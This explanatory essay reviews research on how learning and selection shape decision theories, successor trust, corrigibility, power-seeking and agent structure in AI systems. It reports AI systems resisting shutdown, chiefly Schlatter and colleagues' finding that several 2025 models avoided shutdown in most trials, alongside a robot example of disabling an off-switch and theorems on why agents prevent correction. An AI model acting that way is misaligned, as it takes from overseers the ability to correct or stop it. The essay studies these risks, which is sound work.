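In every row, taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more than taking one. But the policy's value rises with p and is highest when the agent always takes one box. A learner that compares actions therefore favours taking both boxes, while a process that compares policies favours taking one.

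A policy is ratifiable if every action it uses is the best one available, given that the agent is following that policy. In this version of Newcomb's problem, only always taking both boxes is ratifiable. Bell and colleagues proved that if a learner's policy settles, it must settle on a ratifiable one. They assume that the learner eventually almost always takes an action with a near-maximal estimated value, and that its estimates become accurate if its policy settles. The result follows because a learner whose settled policy used an inferior action would accurately estimate that action as worse and stop using it.

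A learner must keep trying every action to estimate all their values accurately. If it stops exploring, it could settle on one-boxing simply because it no longer finds out what taking both boxes would pay. For this case, the paper proves the weaker result that all the actions the settled policy still uses must be equally valuable.

The result also depends on whether the predictor responds to the learner's policy or to its action. If it predicts each individual choice with 99% accuracy, taking one box yields $990,000 on average and taking both yields $11,000, so an ordinary learner will take one. The same learner can therefore look like a causal or an evidential decision theorist, depending on the predictor. Bell and colleagues think their version, in which the predictor responds to the policy, is more realistic for AI systems, because a program's choices can look random to others while its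 source code reveals the probabilities.

### Learners that never settle

Bell and colleagues proved that a ratifiable policy always exists if the environment responds continuously to changes in the policy. But a learner may be unable to reach it.

In the paper's version of Death in Damascus, a man can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and Death, who can predict his policy, goes to each city with the same probability as the man does. Whichever city the man favours, the other is safer. The only ratifiable policy is to choose each city half the time, which is also the best policy. A learner that picks the action with the highest estimate, except when it occasionally explores, can't settle on that policy because it never gives both cities equal probability.

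Other learners give better-looking actions higher probabilities and become more decisive over time. In simulations of a similar problem, where the best policy was to choose Aleppo two-thirds of the time, these learners reliably found that policy if they became decisive slowly enough. But Bell and colleagues constructed a problem with three actions in which such learners almost surely never settle. Its only ratifiable policy is to choose all three equally often, and a learner close to this policy tends to move away from it. The researchers also simulated learners playing rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who copies the learner's probabilities, with a loss counting ten times as much as a win. The learners kept switching between moves, staying with each for longer and longer. The researchers suspect that these learners never settle, but have not proved it.

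Learners that don't settle may do surprisingly well in Newcomb's problem. Suppose a learner explores 1% of the time and estimates each action's value by averaging all its past results. It has mostly taken one box, for an average of $990,000, and has taken both boxes 100 times while exploring, for an average of $991,000, so it switches to taking both. The predictor notices the new policy and probably leaves the opaque box empty, so the learner gets only $1,000. Its average for taking both boxes falls to about $981,000, and it goes back to taking one. With average luck, it will need almost 900 more exploratory attempts before taking both boxes has the higher average again. The learner therefore takes one box nearly all the time, which is consistent with the theorem because its policy never settles. The theorem restricts which policies a learner can settle on, but doesn't predict that such learners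 will usually take both boxes.

### Training a model against its copies

Companies train language models differently, often by sampling a group of responses to the same prompt and making those that score above the group's average more likely. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* describes a 2026 experiment with this method on Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. In the training tasks, the model played a prisoner's dilemma against another instance of itself. A player who cooperated lost one point and gave the other player two, so each gained one point if both cooperated and nothing if both defected.

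The experimenters sampled 16 responses at a time and scored each by its average result against the other 15. Suppose 12 responses cooperate and four defect. A cooperator faces 11 cooperators and four defectors, and averages (11 − 4)/15 ≈ 0.47 points. A defector faces 12 cooperators and three defectors, and averages 24/15 = 1.6 points. Defectors score above the group's average of 0.75, so training makes defection more likely, even though a model that always cooperates earns a point against itself and one that always defects earns nothing.

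The same calculation applies to Newcomb's problem. All responses in a group come from the same model, so the predictor is equally likely to have filled the box for each. Responses that take both boxes score $1,000 more on average, so training reinforces them.

After 70 training steps on 32 such prompts, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely as before to say that causal decision theory is correct. On a separate set of 130 questions about Newcomb-like choices, 24 answers moved from agreeing only with evidential decision theory to agreeing only with causal decision theory, and two moved the other way. The model called cooperation with a twin irrational in none of 20 attempts before training and in 18 of 20 afterwards. Training on behaviour had changed what the model endorsed in the abstract. The experimenters chose tasks that would make the effect easy to observe, and they don't know how large it would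 be in commercial training, where the pressure may be much weaker.

One commenter argued that a training method that lowers a model's score has failed catastrophically. Another replied that this is what the theory of Bell and colleagues predicts, and that nobody has properly worked out the alternative. Both have a point. The method did what its formula rewards, which doesn't include how well the model does against itself.

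### Selection between whole agents

The philosopher Brian Skyrms argued in 1994 that evolution can favour cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma if individuals tend to meet others of their own type. Suppose a share x of a population cooperates, with the payoffs above. With probability r, an individual meets a partner of its own type, and otherwise it meets someone at random. A cooperator's average payoff is

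2[r + (1 − r)x] − 1,

and a defector's is 2(1 − r)x. The difference is 2r − 1, so cooperators leave more offspring than defectors if r is above one half, however rare they are. Biologists will recognise a case of Hamilton's rule, which explains why animals help their relatives.

No individual's choice causes its partner to cooperate. But a type's growth depends on its members' average payoff, which is the expected payoff *given* that an individual cooperates or defects. Evidential decision theory maximises this quantity, though the animals don't have to calculate anything.

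In the Kimi experiment, each response played every other response in its group but never itself, so cooperators met slightly fewer cooperators than defectors did (r = −1/15). If the experimenters had compared different models, each playing only against its own copies, r would have been 1 and cooperation would have won. One commenter suggested a training method of this kind, which makes random changes to a network's parameters and favours the changes that score well. Another compared the result to evolution in separate populations, where defectors can take over each population while the more cooperative populations grow faster and colonise new territory. The outcome would depend on which effect is stronger.

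Bell and colleagues note that most earlier work on learning in Newcomb-like problems had learners assign values directly to policies. Albert and Heiner (2001) studied Newcomb's problem in terms of evolution, and Caspar Oesterheld, one of Bell's co-authors, argued in 2018 that doing what has worked well in the past leads to evidential decision theory. In these models, the learner usually comes to prefer the policy with the highest evidential expected utility among those it considers.

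However, selection between policies doesn't always agree with evidential decision theory. If Alice's family plays the card game for generations, and Bob knows the family's habits, those who hide low cards will lose less money than those who show them. But evidential reasoning recommends showing a low card once Alice has seen it. In such cases, selection favours the updateless policy. The family doesn't need the foresight that makes updateless decision theory demanding, because earlier generations have already tried both policies.

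Someone also has to decide what counts as success. Oesterheld (2019) studied agents that try to maximise a score from an overseer. If the overseer bases this score on expected utility, two decision theories are involved, the one the agent uses to pursue a high score and the one the overseer uses to assign it. For example, an overseer who believes in evidential decision theory might give a high score for one-boxing without looking in the box. An agent that reasons causally would then take one box to get the score. If the overseer based the score only on the money the agent received, the agent's own theory would matter again.

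Designers can also have a learner evaluate policies directly. Bell and colleagues mention algorithms that predict how much reward a whole policy will bring. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) cites their result as a reason for a similar approach, and presents an agent for simple Newcomb-like problems that plans for the worst case its beliefs allow.

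### What language models choose

Advanced language models mostly don't favour causal decision theory, although one might expect them to if reward-driven training does. Oesterheld and colleagues reported in 2024 that models with a better understanding of decision theory were more likely to give evidential answers. Their test, now called DTBench, has 407 questions with correct answers, such as what a given theory recommends, and 130 that ask which choice the model itself favours, according to the research group Epoch AI. Random guessing scores 40% on the first set.

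Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reproduced this finding on recent Claude models. It also found that models understood decision theory better, and gave more evidential answers, when they had more time to think. But Mythos 5's reasoning suggests that it prefers functional decision theory. In 102 transcripts, it worked out what that theory or a related one would recommend. In 90 of them, it concluded that the evidential answer was the same, and it always gave that answer. In the other 12, it thought the two answers differed, and it chose the functional answer in ten.

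In one such case, a perfect predictor sends a letter demanding $100 million from someone who may be facing a scandal that costs $150 million. It sends the letter only if there is no scandal and the recipient will pay, or there is a scandal and the recipient won't pay. Evidential decision theory recommends paying, since anyone who receives the letter and pays turns out to have no scandal. Mythos 5 refused. Selection between policies would also favour refusing, because payers and refusers both lose $150 million when there is a scandal, but payers also lose $100 million when there isn't one.

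We can't conclude that such selection produced Mythos 5's preference, because the model may have learned these arguments from its training text. Anthropic notes that it may also have realised it was being tested. The *Kimi* experimenters found that Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol each named functional decision theory as the correct theory in all 100 attempts. The theorems of Bell and colleagues don't predict this result, and it doesn't show how the models would behave if real money depended on it.

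An informal test from early 2026, *every major llm is a 1 box smoking thirder*, asked seven leading models about Newcomb's problem, and all of them took one box. When the experimenter reduced the million-dollar prize to $1,001, DeepSeek and Kimi switched to taking both. The experimenter saw this as a sign that they had not been reasoning from principle. But if the predictor is 99% accurate, taking one box is now worth about $991 on average and taking both is worth about $1,010, so evidential decision theory recommends the switch. xAI's Grok calculated almost the same figures and still took one box. The test used only a few informal prompts per model, so it is weak evidence about any general disposition.

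In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) tested models' choices in games instead of their opinions about theories. They told nine models how similar their opponent was to them, from 0% to 100%, and asked each to play a prisoner's dilemma ten times at every level. When the prompt didn't mention similarity, all the models except the older GPT-4o defected essentially every time. When the prompt did mention it, six models always defected at 0%, reached full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%, and always cooperated at 100%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most at 80% similarity, in 70% of its choices, but fell back to zero cooperation above that level.

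Some models treated the score as the probability that the opponent would make the same choice as them, and used it to calculate their best choice. If the opponent otherwise defects, cooperating in the game used to train Kimi is worthwhile when this probability is above one half, which is also the threshold for r in the evolutionary model. In their written reasoning, the models mostly appealed to their own payoff rather than the welfare of both players. But some cooperated for poor reasons. Three cooperated even when told only that a similarity score existed but was unavailable, and Kundu and colleagues found that Gemini and Claude also responded to scores that were pure noise. A model that cooperates because a prompt mentions similarity may not be responding to whether the two choices are actually connected.

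### Rewarded behaviour and counterfactuals

None of these results defines what would have happened if an agent had acted differently. In the environments that Bell and colleagues study, every action has a reward under every policy, even policies that never take it, and the researchers specify these rewards in advance. A learner can estimate the rewards by exploring, but the estimates describe occasional departures from its policy, like the security guard's single theft.

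Selection between policies needs no such estimates, because other individuals actually follow the other policies. An agent could use the record of what happened to them as evidence, but it would still have to decide which of them were making the same decision as itself, and the disagreement between the decision theories reappears there. In the card game, Alice could compare herself with everyone who was ever dealt a low card, or with everyone who followed a given rule for both cards, and these comparisons favour different choices.

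*A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* argues that theorists often call one theory the best for Newcomb's problem without specifying an objective measure of performance. It proposes measuring performance by the average utility that each decision rule earns in an explicit causal model. This makes the comparison precise, but the model has to specify how the predictor responds to each rule, and Emmy has no such model of her own world.

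*Extending Environments To Measure Self-Reflection In Reinforcement Learning* (Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues, 2021) makes a stronger claim about what selection produces. It considers environments that can simulate the agent and respond to what it would do in hypothetical situations, and argues that an agent has to reflect on itself to do well on average across many such environments. If this is right, selection in a world full of predictors would favour agents that pay attention to their own hypothetical behaviour. That would be further evidence that there is a workable way to think about untaken actions. But in the five-and-ten problem, an agent that has often taken each bill can learn to choose the ten from habit, without any belief about what the five would have brought this time.

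## Do selection results help an agent trust a more capable successor?

An agent can learn which bill to take by trial and error, but it can't safely learn to build a more capable successor that way, because a bad successor may prevent a second try. Demski and Garrabrant compare the problem to royal succession and to founding an organisation that keeps its purpose over time. In their view, the first agent may be unable to specify exactly what it wants. It also can't check each of the successor's decisions, because the successor is useful only if it can act on knowledge and skills that the first agent lacks.

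The second difficulty doesn't arise in evolution, because parents don't have to understand their offspring. Many variants appear, and those that do well persist. An agent could likewise try out many successors and keep the ones that do well, but this would work only if the trials revealed the properties the agent cares about, and did so in time.

### The Löbian obstacle

Suppose an agent acts only after proving, from a fixed set of axioms, that the action is safe. It wants to build a successor that uses the same axioms and follows the same rule, but finds proofs faster. It can't foresee the successor's actions, so it needs a general argument:

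1. The successor will take an action only if the axioms prove that the action is safe.
2. If the axioms prove that an action is safe, it is safe.
3. Therefore, whatever the successor does will be safe.

The agent can confirm the first step by reading the successor's code. The second step is the kind of premise that Löb's theorem applies to, as in the five-and-ten problem, though it looks harmless because the agent relies on the same axioms itself. If the agent could prove the second step for every action, it could also prove that every action, even blowing up its own laboratory, is safe.

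Yudkowsky and Herreshoff studied this obstacle in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (2013). An agent can avoid it by giving its successor weaker axioms that its own axioms prove reliable. But that successor could trust only a successor with even weaker axioms, so each generation could prove less than the one before.

Trusting a successor without any reason leads to the procrastination paradox. In this paradox, an agent has to press a button once, on any day it likes. Each day it puts this off because it trusts its future self to do it. Its future self reasons the same way, so the agent never presses the button.

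*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent for agents that can reflect on themselves, and constructs two that avoid the problem. In *Understanding Trust* (2025), Demski, Hsia and Rapoport use probabilities instead of proofs, because Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. In their terms, one decision-maker trusts another if the first would not prefer to modify the second. A property "tiles" if agents that have it are not motivated to change it, so it repeats over time like a tile across a floor.

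Demski and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, an agent following a simple version of updateless decision theory never strictly prefers to modify itself, even if it doesn't know what it will do later. Each modification can change only one of the agent's future responses, and the agent must value its later choice at least as highly as if it already knew what the choice would be. They compare this second condition to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move. The later self is also no more capable than the earlier one, so the result doesn't address the hardest part of delegation, which is trusting a more capable successor.

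No selection theorem appears to address the Löbian obstacle. A theorem about which lineages survive would predict an outcome, whereas the obstacle concerns what an agent can justifiably believe before it sees that outcome. Tiling does suggest, however, that agents that can rewrite themselves should tend to lose any property they would prefer to change. For example, an agent that follows causal decision theory and expects to face Newcomb's problem would rather turn itself into a one-boxer, so its decision theory does not tile.

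Logical induction may offer another connection, since its standard of non-exploitability resembles a selection theorem. According to MATS's profile *Abram Demski*, Demski is currently studying when one logical inductor should trust another, where one represents human progress in science and philosophy and the other represents progress in AI.

### Picking the best score

An agent that can't prove a successor trustworthy can test several candidates and keep the one with the highest score. The agent is then running a selection process of its own, and it encounters Goodhart's law. Demski and Garrabrant describe four ways in which a measure can fail:

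- Regressional: the score reflects both quality and luck, so the top scorer was probably lucky. A coach who picks basketball players by height alone will find them less talented than their height suggests.
- Causal: raising the measure does not raise what it usually accompanies. Carrying an umbrella does not make it rain.
- Extremal: the measure tracks quality among ordinary candidates but not among extreme ones.
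- Adversarial: a candidate manipulates the measure.

To illustrate the size of the regressional effect, suppose the candidates' true quality follows a bell curve with an average of 100 points and a standard deviation of 10. The test adds an independent error, which follows a bell curve with an average of zero and the same standard deviation. If the agent tests 100 candidates, the highest score will be about 135 on average. Half of the variance in scores comes from error, so the winner's expected quality is only halfway from 100 to 135, or about 118. If the agent tests 10,000 candidates, the highest score rises to about 154 on average and the winner's expected quality to about 127. Testing more candidates therefore improves the winner's expected quality, but it also widens the average gap between score and quality from about 18 points to 27.

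An agent that knows how large the errors are can correct for them, which may change its choice. Suppose one candidate scores 135 on this test and another scores 130 on a more careful test, whose error has a standard deviation of 5. Quality accounts for 80% of the variance in scores on the careful test, so the second candidate's expected quality is 100 + 0.8 × 30 = 124, and the agent should choose it over the first. The correction is reliable only if the agent has the right model of the candidates and the tests, so the problem of realizability arises again.

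One defence against extremal failures is to search less hard. A "quantilizer" chooses at random from the best few per cent of a trusted group instead of taking the very best. If the average error in the group is at most 0.1 points and the agent picks from the top 1%, it overestimates its choice by at most 0.1/0.01 = 10 points on average. Demski and Garrabrant note that a quantilizer has no special reason to build successors that are also quantilizers.

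Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, proved that no fully automatic test of unlimited behaviour can accept every improvement and reject everything else. A candidate could run a copy of the test on itself, then perform badly if the test accepts it and well if the test rejects it, so either verdict would be wrong. An agent that demanded a proof of improvement before accepting any change, as in Jürgen Schmidhuber's "Gödel machine" design of 2003, would never accept a bad successor, but it would miss infinitely many good ones.

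The trick doesn't work if the test counts only what a candidate does within a time limit, because the candidate can't finish running the test in that time. But Moser and colleagues found that repeated testing with a time limit can go wrong even without an adversary. Suppose an agent solves all ten of its tasks, but too slowly to score any points. Its successor solves one task quickly, fails another and still solves the other eight too slowly. The score rises from 0 to 1, while the number of tasks solved falls from ten to nine. After five such replacements, the score is 5, but the latest agent solves only five tasks. An occasional test with a longer time limit would reveal the loss.

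Statistical methods can limit the chance that a successor is accepted by luck. *SGM* (2025) proposes setting a limit on the total chance of ever accepting a successor that is no improvement, and dividing it among all future tests. A 5% limit could allow a 2.5% chance of error on the first test, 1.25% on the second and so on, halving each time. This guarantee assumes a fixed objective and valid tests, so it does not help if the objective is wrong. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) lists as an open question whether goals and constraints persist when language-model systems repeatedly revise how they improve themselves.

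### Agents that resist correction

Since the first agent may choose badly, it would want to be able to correct its successor. Nate Soares and colleagues introduced corrigibility in 2015 to describe a system that allows this. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) lists their conditions. A corrigible agent tolerates or assists attempts to change it or turn it off, does not deceive or manipulate its programmers, tends to repair broken safety measures, and preserves the programmers' ability to correct it as it develops.

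A simple argument suggests that expected utility maximisers won't be like this. Suppose a robot assigns a value of 10 to finishing its work and 0 to being shut down, and there is a 30% chance that someone will press its shutdown button. Leaving the button alone is worth 7 on average. If the robot can disable the button by giving up 1 unit of value, doing so is worth 9. Its designers might raise the value of shutdown to 12, but then the robot would press the button itself. A value of exactly 10 would make it indifferent, but only until its work went slightly better or worse than expected.

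A reader's review of *Selection Theorems* presents this conflict as an impossibility result that follows from the coherence theorems. But according to a footnote, the researcher Jessica Taylor considers it more of a "research intuition" than a theorem.

Thornley proved a more precise result in 2024. Under six assumptions, an agent that prefers the outcome it expects if nobody presses the button to the one it expects if someone does will reliably try to prevent the pressing, and an agent with the opposite preference will try to cause it. The assumptions include that the agent has transitive preferences, plans by reasoning backwards from later choices, and doesn't care whether it has tampered with the button, apart from the effects of tampering.

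To avoid both outcomes, the agent must have no preference between them. If its preferences are complete, it must be exactly indifferent, and that indifference is as fragile as the value of 10 in the robot example. Thornley therefore proposes preferential gaps, so that the agent would have preferences only between futures of the same length. It would try to do as well as possible in whatever time it had, but would not prefer a later shutdown to an earlier one.

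In 2026, Cullen and colleagues trained agents to behave this way in small grid worlds, where the agents could collect coins and press a button to delay shutdown. The agents learned to choose short and long lives about equally often, and to collect nearly as many coins as possible in each.

Thorstad objects that such agents can perform much worse. For example, if an agent could collect one coin in a short life or 100 in a long one, choosing each half the time would give it 50.5 on average. The loss has no upper limit. However, it arises only when the agent can influence how long it runs, and designers may think the loss worthwhile in those cases. Selection would not produce these agents by default, because training that rewards the total number of coins favours agents that delay shutdown. Cullen and colleagues therefore had to use a different reward.

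Thorstad also argues that the theorem leaves out the effect of a request. His dog would like to eat what it finds on walks, but drops it when he asks. Similarly, a request to shut down may convince an AI agent that carrying on would be harmful, and an agent that respects people's wishes would care about disobeying the request. This reply depends on the successor already sharing some of our values, whereas corrigibility is supposed to protect us if it doesn't. Thorstad answers that an imperfectly aligned agent might still care enough to avoid a catastrophe after an emphatic warning.

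Coherence alone does not force an agent to resist correction. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) gives a method for turning an ordinary goal into one that accepts updates. Each action has a version that blocks updates and a version that allows them. Both versions get the reward the action would be worth if it blocked updates, and the version that allows them gets a small bonus, so the agent always does better by allowing updates. The method also extends to successors the agent builds. An agent with such a goal can be a perfectly coherent maximiser, so the practical question is whether training would give it that goal.

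### Counting goals that favour power

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) examines a well-known attempt by Alexander Turner and colleagues to show that most goals lead agents to avoid shutdown. In 2021, they defined an agent's power in a state as how well it could expect to do from there, averaged over the goals it might have. They proved that if one state offers a copy of all the options available in another, and possibly more, the first state gives at least as much power for most goals. Under similar conditions, moving towards the larger set of options also tends to be optimal.

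For example, suppose an agent can either shut down permanently or enter a corridor with three rooms and stay for good in any one of them. Each of these four final states has a different reward. If the agent cares enough about the future, it will go wherever the reward is highest. A quarter of the ways to assign the rewards put the highest one on shutdown, so three-quarters of the possible goals favour staying on.

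Turner and Prasad Tadepalli extended the argument in 2022 to agents that do not choose optimally. Their version requires only that the process producing the agent is "retargetable", meaning that changing its settings can redirect the agent towards different outcomes. If each setting that leads the agent to shut down has three corresponding settings that lead it to the three rooms, then at least three-quarters of the settings lead it to stay on, even if the agent often makes mistakes.

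Both results count possible goals or settings, but developers do not choose these at random. Thorstad illustrates the problem by replacing shutdown with a large "Dreamland", where the agent can do only harmless things such as counting sheep. If Dreamland has ten rooms and there are three ordinary rooms, ten goals out of 13 have their highest reward in Dreamland. By the same reasoning, most agents would choose to go there. Either adding a Dreamland is an easy way to make dangerous agents harmless, or counting goals is a poor guide to what agents will do.

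The theorems also use "power" to mean being in a good position to achieve one's goals, whatever they are. An agent that wanted to save whales would seek power in this sense. Turner and colleagues conjectured, but did not prove, that agents would accumulate resources at the expense of others.

In 2023, Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar considered only goals that produce the best behaviour in training. They assumed that an agent was equally likely to learn any of these goals, and constructed new situations in which most of the goals favour avoiding shutdown. Thorstad rejects the assumption of equal likelihood because trained systems generalise from their experience. A model that has learned not to steal a garden snake probably won't steal an albino one either. Predicting a trained system's behaviour requires knowing how it generalises, which these theorems don't address.

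Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that requesting the next one would shut them down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, all released in 2025, avoided shutdown in 88% to 95% of trials. When the researchers added an instruction to comply, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind eliminated the behaviour in three leading models by explaining how to carry out the shutdown. Unclear instructions therefore seem to have caused much of the resistance, but perhaps not all of it.

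### What kind of thing are human values?

A successor that accepts correction still has to find out what its predecessor wants. A reward button doesn't solve this, because a capable agent could get more reward by seizing the button. Demski and Garrabrant favour agents that judge each plan by their current estimate of what people value. Such an agent would reject a plan to tamper with the button if it judged the results bad. But someone has to specify how it should learn those values. If it tries to satisfy whatever people end up wanting, it might give them a drug that makes them want only more of the drug.

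Wentworth thinks the most important use of selection theorems is to find out what kind of thing human values are. When Rohin Shah asked how such theorems could lead to solutions in AI alignment, Wentworth replied that inferring people's values requires more and different assumptions, because standard ones such as utility functions are partly wrong. Evolution produced humans, so a theorem about what evolution favours could supply better assumptions. Wentworth wants to use evidence about the brain's internal structure as well as people's behaviour.

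The researcher Charlie Steiner doubted that a single correct description is necessary. For one purpose, he might model people as having beliefs that are simply true or false, and for another, as having probabilities. He also asked Wentworth to imagine two people who want to extract someone's preferences, one as a ranking of actions and the other as a utility function with its own model of the world. Steiner didn't see how a selection theorem would settle their disagreement. He thought we should choose an interface to human values based on what we need it to do, such as let us compare how two models rate the same possible future.

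Wentworth answered that both people could start from whatever structure the theorems identified, then calculate a ranking or an approximate utility function from it. But they can't demand any interface they like, because the system might not fit it. As he put it, "we don't get to arbitrarily choose the type signature". For example, someone might want a room to be either 15°C for sleeping or 25°C for exercising in light clothes. An interface that reports a single best estimate might give 20°C, which suits neither purpose.

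Steiner agreed that imposing a structure can fail. If programmers label some parts of a model "preferences" but train the whole model only to predict behaviour, those parts may end up containing something else. To address this, he proposed a learning method that balances accuracy against simplicity, rather than a theorem about agents.

Wentworth's example shows that some interfaces will mislead us, but it doesn't show that we need a selection theorem to identify them. Studying the person directly could also reveal the two preferred temperatures. A theorem would be more useful if it specified what to look for when behaviour fits several descriptions equally well. Wentworth himself says the existing coherence theorems fail to do this for humans.

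## Does behaving like an agent require being built like one?

When several descriptions fit someone's behaviour equally well, looking inside their head may help, but only if we know what to look for. In 2019, Garrabrant asked whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture. He meant an architecture with something like a world model, a goal, and a search through possible outputs for one that should achieve the goal according to the model. If the implication held, we could infer from a system's agent-like behaviour that it contains these parts.

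A giant lookup table seems to show that something can behave like an agent without being built like one. It lists an action for every possible history of observations, so it can match any agent's behaviour without modelling or searching for anything. But if an agent sees one of ten things at each of 20 steps, its table needs more than 10^20 rows, and Garrabrant suggested that the only way to fill them with good actions may be to use an agent-like architecture. A short program could print every possible table, but someone would then have to search through them for a good one.

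Garrabrant's longer conjecture therefore allows the architecture to be in the program itself, in its causal history, or in the process that brought it to our attention. One reader asked about the Sphex wasp, which always responds to the same stimulus in the same way. Perhaps the wasp is part of a larger agent that did its searching through the lives of ancestral wasps. Garrabrant was inclined to count evolution as agent-like, though he thought it might not get much further than wasp-like behaviour without producing a mesa-optimiser.

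The conjecture is easier to defend if a selection process such as evolution is enough to satisfy it, but it is then less useful for predicting what selection produces. Every evolved or trained system has such a process in its history, so the conjecture would be true of all of them regardless of what they contain.

### From a question to a theorem

*Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* (Wentworth, 2022) asks only about the system itself. Wentworth wants a proof that a system which robustly steers distant parts of the world into a small share of their possible states very probably contains a world model and a search process. The probability should approach one as the system gets larger or optimises harder. Another researcher, Thomas Kwa, had offered $5,000 for a precise statement of the claim with a full proof, or for a disproof and a proof of a weaker version.

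A search process in this sense is a part of the system that accepts any of a fairly broad range of goals and returns a plan for achieving it. It interacts with the rest of the system only through those goals and plans, and it need not try every possible action. The world model is a separate part that takes in observations and answers the search process's queries. Wentworth gives no credit for proving that a system merely acts as if it had these parts. This rule excludes the coherence theorems and the original good regulator theorem. He also rejects any solution that assumes the agent can see the whole state of its environment, as the main theorem of Richens and colleagues does.

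Alex Flint objected in the discussion of Wentworth's essay that modelling and planning need not be separate. An agent could work out what the world is like and then make a plan. Flint's alternative starts with a rough plan and samples several possible worlds. It adjusts the plan slightly to suit each world, giving more weight to those that fit the evidence, and then repeats. It should arrive at the same plan without ever storing an overall picture of the world. However, it needs more computation, so Flint thought it would be interesting to prove that the most efficient version keeps modelling and planning apart. Selection would then favour separate parts wherever wasting computation put an agent at a disadvantage.

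Commenters also looked for things that steer the world without planning. A virus might make a whole population cough, and a computer program might take over many other computers. But a virus that can't evolve will fail once people develop immunity or a vaccine, and the program will fail once someone fixes the flaw it exploits, so neither steers the world robustly. An evolving population is harder to dismiss because it does adapt, and it is unclear where its world model or planning would be.

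*Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* (Altair, 2024) outlines a possible theorem. It considers running every policy in every environment of some class, then discarding policies that perform badly or have very long descriptions. The limit on description length excludes large lookup tables but is high enough for an ideal agent to pass. Altair hopes to show that the remaining policies must have at least a certain degree of agent structure, and that this minimum rises with longer tests and stricter standards. The environments have to be varied. If they were all mazes without loops, a policy that always followed the left-hand wall would solve every one without being an agent in any interesting sense.

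Altair does not consider this a conjecture yet, because he has not defined most of its terms, including the degree of agent structure. He also notes that his setting is not embedded. The policy and the environment have separate states and exchange only observations and actions. A proof would therefore describe how Alexei is built, and we would need another argument to extend it to Emmy.

*Agent structure problem* explains why Dovetail, the research group Altair belongs to, would welcome either answer. If the idea is mostly true, observers can use a system's behaviour alone to put a limit on how agentic it is. If it is false, some systems perform reliably across many environments without being agents, and people might be able to build those instead of more dangerous ones.

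### Ruling out tables

The results so far are modest. *Ruling Out Lookup Tables* (Harwood, 2025) shows how to rule out a lookup table if we know the length of the program that produces the behaviour. Suppose the program is 10,000 bits long and has correctly answered 502 questions, and the questions and answers are all different. A table would need 1,004 different entries. Even the most efficient code needs about 9.97 bits for each entry, or 10,011 in total, so the program is too short to contain the table.

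The program could still use a table for part of the work. To square the last digit of a number, for example, it could extract the digit and look up its square in a ten-row table. Harwood accepts this as a way of computing the function because extracting the digit captures something general about the function. His result, which he calls a "very weak" selection theorem, rules out one structure without establishing any other.

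*Robust Finite Policies are Nontrivially Structured*, which came out of a Dovetail fellowship, gets slightly further by considering how a policy performs as its environment grows. For example, if every task in an endless list requires at least one left turn and one right turn, a robot that always turns left fails them all. A robot with a finite lookup table can succeed at the tasks in its table, but it has to use the same default action everywhere else, so its number of successes eventually stops growing.

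Now suppose a robot's total keeps growing as the list gets longer. The robot must then turn left in infinitely many situations and right in infinitely many others. If it has finitely many internal states, it can do this only by returning to some of them, so it must contain a loop that it can go round any number of times before turning left, and likewise for turning right. Given finitely many states, then, the robot's behaviour implies something about its internal structure. But a robot that alternated between left and right would have such loops too, and the essay calls them "a long way from" what an agent would need.

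### Searching during training or afterwards

Excluding tables does not explain why selection would favour search. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) addresses this question. It defines an optimiser by its internal structure, as a system that searches for options that score highly on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap is not an optimiser in this sense, because although it keeps water in a bottle, its designer did the optimising. Similarly, plants mostly follow rules that evolution selected, while humans also search for plans of their own.

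Some tasks don't require search. *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization* points out that simple rules are enough to play tic-tac-toe perfectly, whereas search seems to have helped humans survive in the savanna. Search is more useful when the right strategy varies more with circumstances.

Wentworth restates the argument by measuring optimisation in bits. Each bit halves the number of strategies still under consideration. Training can supply these bits by selecting a system that already has a good strategy, or the system can supply them itself by searching at run time. Anything fixed during training has to work in every environment the system may meet, but a search at run time can use information about the environment the system is in.

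Suppose a navigation program has to find the one fast route among 1,024 routes through a town. Since 1,024 is 2^10, this takes ten bits of optimisation. If the program serves only one town, training can find the route and the program can store it in ten bits. If it serves 1,000 towns with unrelated street plans, storing a route for each takes 10,000 bits. A program that reads a map and searches for the best route might take 500 bits, however many towns it serves. That is 50 times as long as one stored route, but shorter than the stored routes for more than 50 towns. In a town outside the training set, a stored route has only a one in 1,024 chance of being right, while the search still works.

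The advantage depends on the program having a map at run time and enough time to use it. If checking a route takes a tenth of a second, checking all 1,024 takes almost two minutes, but recalling one is immediate. The best route must also vary in a way that no simple rule captures. If the river road were fastest in every town, a program that always chose it would beat both alternatives. Finally, the search needs accurate predictions. With a poor map, it will tend to choose a route whose travel time the map underestimates, which is another example of Goodhart's law.

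Also, an algorithm that saves space in a program may not save space in a neural network. A program can run the same few lines for every round of a search, but a network that processes its input in a single pass needs separate weights for each round, so a search algorithm with short code may take up much more space in the network. Networks that reuse the same weights for several rounds of computation avoid this problem.

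Wentworth regards the argument as informal and thinks proving it is a promising research direction. His gooder regulator theorem captures part of it, because the regulator also waits for information before deciding. But the theorem's result depends on limiting the regulator's memory, and it doesn't describe a process that selects regulators.

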